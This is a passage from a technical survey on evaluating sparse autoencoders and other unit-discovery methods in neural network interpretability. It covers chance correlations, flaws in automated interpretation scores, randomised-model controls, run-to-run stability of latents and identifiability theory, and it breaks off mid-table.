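| Detection | Judge whether the unit is active in a passage | How well the verdicts separate active from inactive passages |
| Fuzzing | Judge whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the description | How well the verdicts separate correct from incorrect marks |

The inactive passages are usually random text, which makes detection fairly easy. Suppose a latent is active only on "cheese" but its description is "food". In a test with 50 active and 50 random passages, the scoring model will match all the active ones to the description. If 5 of the random passages mention other foods, it will wrongly match those too. Its accuracy will still be 95%, even though the description is far too broad.

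### The best of many matches

A researcher who compares 2,000 units with a tag and reports the strongest correlation will find something even if no unit has anything to do with the tag. For one unrelated unit and N independent tokens, the correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√N. The largest of K such values is roughly √(2 ln K) standard deviations above zero, so the strongest chance correlation is about

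√(2 ln K / N)

The table compares 2,000 units with 73,728, the size of a dictionary discussed below.

| Independent tokens | Standard deviation for one unit | Largest of 2,000 | Largest of 73,728 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Having few tokens weakens the evidence much more than having many units does. A correlation of 0.3 would be strong evidence with 10,000 independent tokens but no evidence with 100.

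The formula gives only a rough estimate. For 2,000 independent units, the estimate is slightly too high because the formula assumes the largest value is 3.9 standard deviations, when it is usually nearer 3.4. The estimate is too low when the tokens depend on one another, as neighbouring words in a text do. If every 20 words carried only as much information as one independent token, 1,000 words would count as 50, and the strongest chance correlation would be about 0.55.

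The formula also fails for rare tags. Suppose a method sorts 5,000 words into 2,000 groups, and a tag applies to only three of the words. If a group containing one of those words has three members, its correlation with the tag is at least 0.33, but the formula gives 0.06.

A shuffled-label control avoids these approximations. The researcher leaves the units as they are, randomly reassigns the tags to the words and records the best correlation. Repeating this a few hundred times shows how high the best correlation gets by chance, for tags and units exactly as common as the real ones. If neighbouring words have related tags, it is better to move long stretches of tags together to preserve this dependence. Another safeguard is to choose the best unit on one half of the text and report its correlation on the other half.

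The same reasoning applies to comparisons between atoms. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* measures how similar each atom is to its closest match in another dictionary and compares this with the best matches that random dictionaries would produce.

Shuffling and splitting the text reveal chance matches between a unit and a tag, but not matches with an uninteresting cause, such as spelling. A stricter control assigns each distinct word a random tag and uses that tag every time the word occurs. A unit that groups every occurrence of "'s" could match one of these random tags perfectly, which would show that a unit can match a tag perfectly without tracking grammar.

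A random direction that carries real information can also pass these checks. If the activation vectors for food words differ on average from the rest, they will differ at least slightly along almost any direction. Among tens of thousands of random directions, some will separate food words quite well, and equally well in new text and old. To find out how well, a researcher has to test random directions alongside the discovered units.

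### Problems with interpretation scores

A description can also score well because of how the test was built. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests for 500 latents of the small language model GPT-2, stored on Neuronpedia, a public website about latents and their descriptions. In passages that activate a latent, the strongest activation is usually exactly in the middle, so the middle token is marked. In inactive passages, the marks almost always fall elsewhere.

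A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token has a mark, without using the description or the text, reached an accuracy of 97.9%, averaged over active and inactive passages. The language models that had read the descriptions reached 83.8%. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software's code, but a rule that only counts the marks, and so doesn't depend on their exact positions, did almost as well.

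There is little sign that the language models used the shortcut. In the few cases where the middle token pointed to the wrong answer, they mostly gave the right one. But a high score on this test doesn't show that the description helped.

Chen then built a fairer simulation test from passages cut at random points. On 49 latents, a commercial model called Jev predicted the activations with an average correlation of 0.331 using the right descriptions and 0.013 after Chen shuffled them among the latents, so the descriptions do contain information about their latents. Jev had scored 0.478 on the Neuronpedia passages, so the usual test probably inflates scores, although the two sets of passages differed in length and in the share of inactive text. Latents that scored well on one set tended to score well on the other.

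Scores for individual units can be very unstable. van der Ben and colleagues scored the same latents repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. When they drew a new random sample of examples, the ten latents with the highest simulation or detection scores overlapped with the previous top ten about as much as two random selections would. In the small model Pythia-160M, the choice of sample accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores, while the design of the autoencoder accounted for less than 7%. Rewording the descriptions had little effect on simulation and detection scores, but fuzzing scores were unreliable even when only the wording changed.

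A score averaged over many latents is steadier than the score of a single latent. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran automated interpretation five times on one autoencoder with different random seeds. The average score was 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004 between runs. The average is therefore repeatable if the procedure stays fixed, but one latent's score is weak evidence about that latent.

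### Names that people accept

Machine-written names can still be good. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, tested names from a library of 33,732 concepts. To build the library, they had a language model tag millions of passages, clustered similar tags and had the model name each cluster.

The human raters saw only a list of words that are unusually common in a concept's passages. Madsen and colleagues ranked the words by

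lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

which compares how common word w is in passages with concept c and in passages overall. A lift of 5 means that the word is five times as common when the concept is present.

Nine people came up with names for a sample of 100 concepts. Eight people then rated candidate names for 34 of these concepts on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing where each name came from.

| Candidate name | Average rating |
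|---|---|
| Written by the language model | 3.98 |
| Written by another person | 3.50 |
| Taken from a different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| Taken from a nearby concept in a subject classification | 2.08 |

The low ratings for the wrong names matter most, because they show that people weren't just approving any plausible name. The comparison between machine and human names is less even, because the language model had seen 50 to 100 tags from each cluster, whereas the people who wrote names had only the word list. Madsen and colleagues had discarded about 17,000 of the original 80,000 clusters because their tags didn't fit together well. Even after this, 17% of the human ratings described a word list as incoherent or noisy.

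The clusters also came from tags on text, not from a network's activations. The study is good evidence that a language model can name a group of related words, but it provides no evidence about whether a network has a matching unit.

Mallavarapu and Gu, whose style axes were described earlier, did start from activations. They asked people whether the machine-written name of each axis fitted texts steered in either direction along it. Of the ratings, 75.6% were 4 or 5 out of 5. The raters didn't score any wrong names for comparison, so it is hard to know how generous they were. The names also came from such texts, so we should expect a reasonable fit.

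### Accurate names in an untrained network

If a name fits, the unit responds consistently to something in the input, but units in an untrained network can do this too. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025, revised 2026), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained autoencoders on copies of these models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average size and spread. They then described 100 latents from each autoencoder and scored the descriptions, mainly by fuzzing.

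In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. The autoencoders also rebuilt the activations of both versions about equally well by several measures. The gap was wider in the smallest models. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that interpretation scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

Another control shows that the scores aren't meaningless. Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random input vector for every token, so two occurrences of "cheese" had unrelated vectors. The scores fell almost to chance. In the randomised models, by contrast, "cheese" always starts from the same vector, even if that vector is random. A latent can therefore be active only on "cheese", and "the word cheese" will describe it accurately.

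Most latents in the randomised models do seem to be of this kind. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if latents there stood for more abstract concepts. In the randomised models, activity stayed concentrated on one or a few tokens. The interpretation score didn't measure this difference.

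It is still surprising that sparse autoencoders work so well on random activity, and Heap and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the input already has a sparse structure, which random layers preserve. Suppose an input vector is x = Dz, where z lists the strengths of a few active concepts and D contains their directions. Multiplying by a table of random weights W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The same few concepts are active at the same strengths, but their directions have changed. An autoencoder can find the new directions just as it would have found the old ones.

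The other explanation is that random layers create sparse structure themselves. Heap and colleagues passed pure noise through a small random network and trained autoencoders on its output. The autoencoders could describe this output almost as sparsely as the output for structured input. The researchers found some support for both explanations and left open which matters more in a full transformer.

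If the structure comes from the input, a latent can describe the data accurately without being evidence that the network learned anything. The trained models may still have learned concepts, and Heap and colleagues don't claim otherwise. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers accepted the results but thought the scoring procedure partly explained them.

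### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues ran a different test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Using activations from fully trained language models, they compared fully trained autoencoders with three baselines that kept parts of the autoencoder at or near random values.

1. Frozen decoder: the atoms keep their random starting directions. Only the encoder learns.
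2. Soft-frozen decoder: each atom can move, but its cosine similarity to its starting direction must stay at or above 0.8. The encoder learns freely.
3. Frozen encoder: the weights that detect each latent stay random. Only the activation thresholds and the atoms learn.

The main tests used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 atoms. These are the results for BatchTopK, a common design that works like TopK but sets the number of active latents for a whole batch of activation vectors rather than for each vector.

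| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activation vectors that the autoencoder reproduces. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the latent most closely linked to a concept, and guessing would score 0.5. For the editing score, the researchers replace, for example, some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language.

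The interpretability evaluation used a language model to describe 200 latents from each autoencoder, followed by a detection test. The trained autoencoder scored 0.90, and the best baseline, the soft-frozen decoder, scored 0.87. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

The paper's main claim is that the baselines match trained autoencoders, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But no single baseline came that close on all three tests. Each baseline figure is the best score any baseline got on that test, from the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen decoder for interpretability and editing.

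The baselines are also less random than their names suggest, especially the soft-frozen decoder. Its encoder learns without restriction and determines when each latent is active. The interpretability and probing tests depend only on when a latent is active, so a latent could detect food words perfectly even if its atom pointed in a random direction.

The soft-frozen atoms also learn a good deal. An atom that must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction can still turn by up to 37 degrees. That is enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a concept direction that was at right angles to its starting direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions usually have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so an atom that has turned this far toward a concept is no longer random in any useful sense.

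Korznikov and colleagues chose the limit of 0.8 because ordinary autoencoders also seem to change little while they make most of their progress. After 5% of training, one autoencoder explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its atoms still pointed close to their starting directions. The team also calculates that a given concept direction has practically no chance of lying within the permitted range of any of the 73,728 atoms. The soft-frozen dictionary therefore can't contain an atom that points straight at the concept, but it can contain one that leans strongly towards it, which may be enough for these tests.

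The paper's best answer to this objection is a version with a tighter limit, a minimum similarity of 0.95, which lets an atom turn by only 18 degrees. Probing accuracy then falls to 0.637, the editing score to 0.681, and explained variance to 0.691. The trained autoencoder clearly does better than this at probing, but by less than one would expect if the test depended on finding the right directions.

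The editing results are weaker evidence than they look. The score averages whether the intended fact changes and whether the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. In layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, one autoencoder with a frozen decoder explained none of the variance and was at chance in probing, but it scored 0.485 for editing. The fully trained autoencoder of the same design scored only 0.527, so the test can't show much about either.

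Across all the models and layers, the trained autoencoders beat the partly random ones more often than the headline result suggests. With three runs of each, they were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Training does improve the dictionary, but a partly random dictionary still scores surprisingly close to a trained one. Korznikov and colleagues present the work as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders. There appears to be no direct published reply.

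### Data with a known answer

The frozen baselines can't show how many of a network's concepts an autoencoder finds, because nobody has the full list. Korznikov and colleagues therefore also made artificial activation vectors from a list of their own. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each vector as

x = Σᵢ bᵢ cᵢ fᵢ

Here fᵢ is the direction of feature i, bᵢ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't, and cᵢ is its strength. About 20 features were present in each vector. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at once, both of which matched the data.

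To measure recovery, the researchers found, for each true feature, the atom with the highest cosine similarity to it. By the same reasoning as for chance correlations, even a random dictionary of this size would usually contain an atom with a similarity of nearly 0.4, so a similarity of 0.8 or more is well above chance.

One experiment compared four sparse autoencoder designs: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU (which learns a separate activation threshold for each latent) and Matryoshka (which trains smaller dictionaries inside larger ones). When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK had a close match for only 3 of the 3,200 features.

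In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%. Autoencoders can therefore reconstruct the data about equally well but recover very different shares of the true features.

These percentages give a very rare feature the same weight as a very common one. The researchers drew each feature's probability of occurring evenly on a logarithmic scale, from about 3 in a million to 6 in a hundred. As a result, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% for about 99%. Since the autoencoders recovered mainly the most common features, they missed a much smaller share of occurrences than of features, though they would still be likely to miss a rare concept.

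The artificial data are also more crowded than the real activations. They have one active feature for every 5 dimensions, while the Gemma autoencoders in the table above use one active latent for every 14. Their features also occur independently, unlike real concepts. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, artificial data in which many features form hierarchies, and TopK again came closest to the true directions.

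Partly frozen TopK autoencoders also scored close to trained ones on Gemma, but this doesn't justify the paper's conclusion that TopK's success is an artefact of artificial data. Scores that can't show whether an autoencoder has recovered the right features also can't show that TopK failed to recover them.

### Tests that notice training

A useful score should at least improve as an autoencoder learns. Chanin checked this for SAEBench, a widely used collection of tests, by scoring autoencoders at many points during training. Two of the tests remove latents linked to a concept and measure the effect on probes. With 500 latents removed, the scores on these tests fell as training went on, which would mean that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one.

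Probing on the 113 datasets collected by Kantamneni and colleagues was the most reliable test, although even this separated variants of the same design poorly. Chanin used SynthSAEBench to check whether several tests gave higher scores to autoencoders that had recovered more of the true features. This check couldn't include automated interpretation, because the artificial features have no meaning for a language model to describe.

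Another check uses human annotations. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matches latents from an image model to concepts people have marked in photographs. The matching score dropped clearly when the researchers replaced trained autoencoders with an untrained one or random activations. Two other scores hardly changed, and one was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones.

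This test uses the labels that the search was meant to avoid, though only after the units have been found. A match with an annotated concept can be evidence that a unit is real, but a unit with no match could be an artefact or could represent a concept that nobody thought to annotate.

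## Does a second run find the same units?

Repeating the search is one way to check whether a unit is an artefact, and it requires no labels. An autoencoder starts training from random numbers. If a latent appears with one set of starting numbers but not another, it may reflect those numbers more than the network being studied.

Stability is agreement between the units that separate runs of a method find, so researchers can measure it by comparing runs. To establish identifiability, they have to prove that the data and the method's assumptions allow only one set of units, apart from the units' order and sign.

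Two runs of k-means can disagree because one stops at a worse answer or because several answers are equally good. Suppose k-means has to sort four points into two groups, and the points lie at the corners of a rectangle, (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). Splitting left from right is best, with a total squared distance of 4 to the group means, compared with 16 for splitting top from bottom. But if k-means starts with one centre at the top and one at the bottom, it stops at the worse split, because every point is already nearest to its own group's mean. If the points form a square instead, both splits are equally good, so better training can't guarantee that two runs agree.

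### Matching two dictionaries

Separate runs produce their atoms in different orders, so researchers compare every atom in one dictionary with every atom in the other, usually by cosine similarity. Here is an invented example with three atoms in each dictionary.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

A2 and A3 are both closest to B2. If we match each A atom to its closest B atom and allow repeats, the similarities are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, and all three A atoms seem to have a counterpart. One-to-one matching uses each B atom only once and picks the pairing with the highest total similarity. Pairing A2 with B2 leaves B3 for A3, for a total of 0.90 + 0.30 = 1.20. Pairing A3 with B2 leaves B3 for A2, for a total of 0.80 + 0.60 = 1.40, so A3 is matched to B2 even though A2 is closer to B2. The Hungarian algorithm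 finds the best pairing without trying them all, which would be impossible with thousands of atoms.

Researchers can report the result as an average similarity, here 0.78, or as the share of pairs above a threshold. Two of the three pairs are above the common threshold of 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses both kinds of measure and a stricter count that also compares the encoder weights, which are used to detect each latent.

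A similarity of 0.7 is far above chance. By the formula in the previous section, an atom's best match among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.16.

### How much two runs share

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting values. They matched the latents in each pair twice, once by encoder weights and once by atoms. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same counterpart, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

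Two autoencoders trained on an MLP layer in Pythia-160M, each with 32,768 latents, shared 42% of them. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 latents, shared 30%. Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of the unshared latents had poor descriptions, but some had good ones. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 in a detection test. Its assigned counterpart in the other run had a similarity of about 0.10 and responded to short fragments inside longer words. The citation latent may well represent something real that the other run missed. A dictionary holds a limited number of latents, so absence from a second run doesn't prove that a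 latent is an artefact.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. They also worked on Pythia-160M, and reported a consistency of 0.80 for TopK autoencoders. This is the average similarity after one-to-one matching, not the share of latents that the runs have in common. For example, the average would be 0.80 if 60% of pairs were identical and the rest had a similarity of 0.5.

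The choice of measure doesn't explain the whole difference. In one comparison by Song and colleagues, 13,640 of 16,383 matched pairs, or 83%, had a similarity above 0.58. This comparison used a looser threshold than 0.7 and ignored the encoder, but 83% is still about twice the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found. Song and colleagues' dictionaries were also half the size, and Paulo and Belrose found that smaller dictionaries agree more. Song and colleagues also tried several settings for each design and kept the most consistent one, so their result shows that high agreement is possible but doesn't show that it is typical of autoencoders.

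Common latents were more stable than rare ones. Latents that fired fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51 to their counterparts, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent ones. A latent for a rare concept may therefore not reappear in a second run.

### Reconstruction improves before the units settle

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million, using the same strict definition of a match as Paulo and Belrose. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B.

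| Training tokens | BatchTopK: same counterpart | BatchTopK: strict match | ReLU: strict match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 47.3% |

"Same counterpart" means that matching by encoder and matching by atoms give the same latent in the reference, however low the similarities. A strict match also requires both similarities to exceed 0.7.

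Reconstruction was nearly complete much earlier. One ReLU autoencoder with 16,384 latents scored 0.993 after 5 million tokens and 0.995 after 500 million, on a scale where 1 means the model predicts as well from the rebuilt activity as from the original. Interpretation scores didn't rise consistently with more data. A researcher who watched only these scores could stop training while most of the units were still changing.

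The matching figures may be too high. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, the latents have the same position in both dictionaries (2782 with 2782, and 1507 with 1507). That would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different random values. If they started from the same values, some latents may match for that reason. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of autoencoders. DeepMind told them that every autoencoder in it started from the same seed, which may explain why other researchers found such good matches between neighbouring layers.

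It is also unclear how much of the remaining disagreement more data would remove. Two runs of 500 million tokens each, with different starts, would give a ceiling to compare with the 28.9%. That ceiling could be well below 100%, judging by Paulo and Belrose's results with 8 billion tokens on Pythia.

### What the unstable latents are like

Measuring how often a latent reappears takes more than two runs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, again changing only the starting values. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained an atom with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

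About 52% of latents were stable and 10% unstable, with the rest in between. The design of the autoencoder made a large difference.

| Design | Average active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

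HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several different numbers of active latents. In this table, the designs that rebuild the activity better are also less stable. Paulo and Belrose likewise found ReLU autoencoders more stable than TopK ones, but Song and colleagues found the reverse. One possible reason is that many latents in Song and colleagues' ReLU autoencoders almost never fired, which lowered their average stability.

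Allowing more active latents also reduces stability. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), stability rose with training when 64 or 128 latents could be active at once, but stayed near zero with 256. The paper also offers a test of stability that takes less compute than training many autoencoders. With 64 active latents, six statistics from a single run predicted, with an AUROC of 0.869, which latents were stable.

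Gerasimov and colleagues then switched off some latents to see how much they mattered. Unstable latents fire less often than stable ones, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%, so the researchers switched off four times as many of them. Even so, removing unstable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones. Unstable latents also tended to have more superficial descriptions. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their descriptions, compared with 11.3% of those for stable latents.

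Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable latents are different descriptions of the same region rather than noise. Suppose that some of the activity is spread evenly around a circle. One run might cover the circle with three atoms at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with atoms at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each atom is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart in the other run, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so all six count as unmatched even though both sets span the same plane. The rings that Bhalla and colleagues found in language models could cause this kind of disagreement.

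The researchers reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 of 100 features lay in one plane. Those 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, while the other 80 reappeared in almost all of them. In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by the unstable atoms in one run also described those in other runs well.

The GPT-2 evidence is less striking than the plane example. By the researchers' measure, the unstable atoms filled 59–65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. A random subspace covering 60% of the dimensions would contain about 60% of any vector's squared length, so some overlap between runs is inevitable. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that every unstable latent arises this way.

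When the researchers trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although descriptions of the latents could still score highly. Measuring stability is therefore a useful addition to the checks in the previous section, because it can help distinguish a trained network from a random one when interpretation scores fail to.

### When only one answer is possible

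Whether the remaining disagreement is avoidable depends on identifiability, meaning whether the data can determine a single set of concepts. More runs can't settle this. The difficulty appears with only two concepts. Suppose two independent quantities follow bell curves with the same spread. Plotted against each other, they form a round cloud. Rotating the axes by any angle gives two new quantities that are also independent and have the same bell curves, so no amount of data can show which pair the network uses.

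In 2019, Locatello and colleagues proved that this problem applies generally to methods that try to separate independent factors without labels. Unless such a method makes assumptions about both the model and the data, other sets of factors that mix the original ones fit the data equally well.

*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a general way to check whether a method's assumptions are strong enough to determine the concepts. Some assumptions are about how the concepts are distributed, and others are about how the concepts produce the activity. Each set of assumptions permits certain ways of replacing the concepts with different ones. A replacement can fit the data only if both sets permit it, so the check consists of finding the replacements permitted by both.

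For the two bell curves, if we assume only that the concepts combine linearly, any reversible linear change to them fits the data equally well. If the concepts must also be independent and equally spread, only rotations and reflections fit equally well. If at most one of these independent concepts may follow a bell curve, they are identifiable except for their order and signs. This is a classical result from independent component analysis, a method for separating mixed signals.

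Sparse dictionaries rely on a different assumption, that at most k atoms are active at once. Suppose that two different codes, meaning lists of latent strengths, give the same activation vector:

Dz = Dz′, so D(z − z′) = 0

If two codes produce the same activity from D, the table of atoms, then their difference produces zero. Each code uses at most k atoms, so the difference uses at most 2k. Under the spark condition, no set of 2k atoms can cancel out, so the two codes must be identical.

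The dictionary from an earlier example, with atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), meets the condition for k = 1 because no two of its atoms are parallel, but not for k = 2, because the third atom is a mixture of the first two.

The condition makes the code unique when the dictionary is known. To identify the dictionary as well, the data must contain enough different combinations of atoms. A theorem that Song and colleagues use guarantees this with a suitable set of

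k · (number of ways to choose k atoms)²

activation vectors. For 16,384 atoms with 64 active, that number has more than 360 digits. The theorem says only that this many are enough, so far fewer may do, but it can't guarantee the result of a real training run.

Song and colleagues argue that TopK training pushes a dictionary towards meeting the theorem's conditions. But one condition is perfect reconstruction, and the TopK autoencoder in the table above left about 11% of the variance unexplained. Squires and Ravikumar point out that ordinary sparse autoencoders assume sparsity and linearity but not the spark condition, so the classical guarantee doesn't apply to them.

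Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries trained on part of the data and on all of it will agree as the data grow without limit. But they assume identifiability and successful training, so the proof doesn't explain why real dictionaries should agree.

The network also has to store its concepts in a form that a sparse dictionary can recover. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) proved that the best representation for a network trained to classify inputs allows the concepts to be recovered if they are sparse and meet a spark condition, and if the network has enough neurons for everything that affects the labels. With too few neurons, the best representation is generally nonlinear, and a method that adds up fixed directions may fail to recover the concepts.

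### The same dictionary can give different codes

Even if two runs learn the same dictionary, they may identify different concepts in the same activity. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that some dictionaries allow two encoders to rebuild the activity equally well while activating different latents. For example, two runs could both learn exactly the atoms in the three-atom dictionary, but one might describe (0.6, 0.8) with the third atom and the other with the first two.

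To rule this out, Nelson and colleagues require that atoms used together be nearly at right angles. More precisely, they take the atoms active for any two inputs and require every combination z of those atoms to satisfy

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

A small δ means that the rebuilt vector is about as long as the code, so different atoms can't largely cancel each other out. This is an approximate version of the restricted isometry property that covers only the combinations of atoms that occur in the data. The classical version covers every possible combination, which is far too many to check.

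It is easy to see why this helps when two runs have the same dictionary. If codes z and z′ both rebuild a vector with an error of length e or less, the vectors they rebuild are at most 2e apart. The condition then gives

‖z − z′‖ ≤ 2e / √(1 − δ)

so a small error forces the codes to be close. Nelson and colleagues prove a similar result for two dictionaries learned separately, provided the data contain sufficiently varied combinations of atoms.

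Real errors are too large for this simple bound to be very informative. In a test on Pythia-160M, where activation vectors had length 1, the TopK autoencoder had a mean squared error of 0.166, equivalent to an error of length 0.41. Even with δ = 0, the bound allows the two codes to differ by up to 0.81, about four-fifths of the activation vector's length.

The codes did differ in practice. After one-to-one matching, the atoms of two TopK autoencoders had an average similarity of 0.813, but the sets of latents they activated overlapped by only 39.8%. With 40 latents active in each, they shared about 23. Some of this disagreement must come from differences between the dictionaries themselves, so the result isn't a pure example of the theorem. But it shows that two autoencoders can have a consistency score of 0.8 and still disagree a lot about which latents are active on a particular token.

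Letting latents have negative as well as positive strengths raised the overlap to 63.1%, or about 31 latents in common. A dictionary then doesn't need separate atoms for opposite directions. Adding a penalty that pushed atoms towards the new condition lowered the overlap to 52.6% on Pythia but raised it from 52.4% to 58.5% on an image model. The condition explains well when codes should be unique, but training for it doesn't yet reliably increase the overlap between runs.

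### Clusters and chunks

The results of Wu and colleagues' unsupervised chunk discovery, like those of k-means, depend on the starting points. The usual remedy is to run k-means from many starting points and keep the result with the best score. This helps if one grouping is clearly best, but not if several very different groupings score almost equally well.

Clustering can be identifiable under strong assumptions. If the activation vectors come from a fixed number of bell-shaped clouds, each with its own centre and spread, then by a classical result only one set of clouds could have produced their distribution. Squires and Ravikumar include this case in their framework. The result is little help if the activity lies along a ring or a smooth curve, because then there are no separate clouds to recover.

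A researcher could easily compare a second run of chunk discovery on *Emma*, from a new starting point, with the original run by matching the 2,000 atoms in each layer. They would need to subtract the average activation first, because the direction that all activations share could otherwise make unrelated atoms look like matches.

Agglomerative clustering has no random start, so a second run on the same vectors returns the same tree. That agreement gives no information about the network. A useful test has to change something, such as the text, and check whether the same groups return.

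Comparing different networks is harder. Wu and colleagues found similar numbers of chunks across recurrent architectures, which is some evidence that the method responds to the pattern in the data. But the chunks themselves may still differ. Suppose two networks read A, B, C, D, E, E. One search groups the steps as AB, CD and EE, and the other as AC, BD and EE. Both find three chunks of two steps, but only EE is the same.

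Chunks from two networks can be matched by when they occur. Both networks read the same sequence, and the researcher measures how much the steps in each chunk overlap with those in its counterpart. In the example, EE overlaps completely, while AB and AC share one step out of three. Cosine similarity can't be used here, because neuron 3 in one network doesn't correspond to neuron 3 in the other, and the networks may have different numbers of neurons.

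A high overlap would be stronger evidence than a similar number of chunks, especially for chunks that depend on context. If separately trained networks all assigned D to different chunks in ABCD and CDAB, the current letter alone couldn't explain the agreement. The fixed-point graphs that Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared across networks come closer to this standard, because the graphs match in how their states are connected as well as in how many states they have.

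### Repeatable directions that aren't concepts

A list of units that changes with every random start can't be *the* list of concepts in a network, though a unit that appears in only some runs may still describe something real. A list that stays the same can also be wrong, because a method can make the same mistake every time.

Principal component analysis, which Mallavarapu and Gu used to find axes of style, has no random start. Its directions, called components, are unique apart from their signs, provided they capture different amounts of variation. A new sample of text will give almost the same leading directions if it is large enough.

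Suppose a network represents two independent concepts along directions 60 degrees apart, and both vary equally. The first principal component lies halfway between them, 30 degrees from each, because both concepts contribute to the variation in that direction. The second is at right angles to the first, so it measures the difference between the concepts. The components account for 75% and 25% of the variation. These shares are far enough apart that every large sample gives the same two components, even though neither points along either concept.

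## Does the network use the units that are found?

A unit can recur reliably, and every run of a method can find it, even if it has no effect on the network's output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a tiny network that reads a number x, computes three hidden neurons (h₁, h₂ and h₃) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, so h₁ has no effect on the output.

| Neuron | Value when the input is x | Weight in the output | Contribution |
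|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | x | 0 | 0 |
| h₂ | 0 | 2 | 0 |
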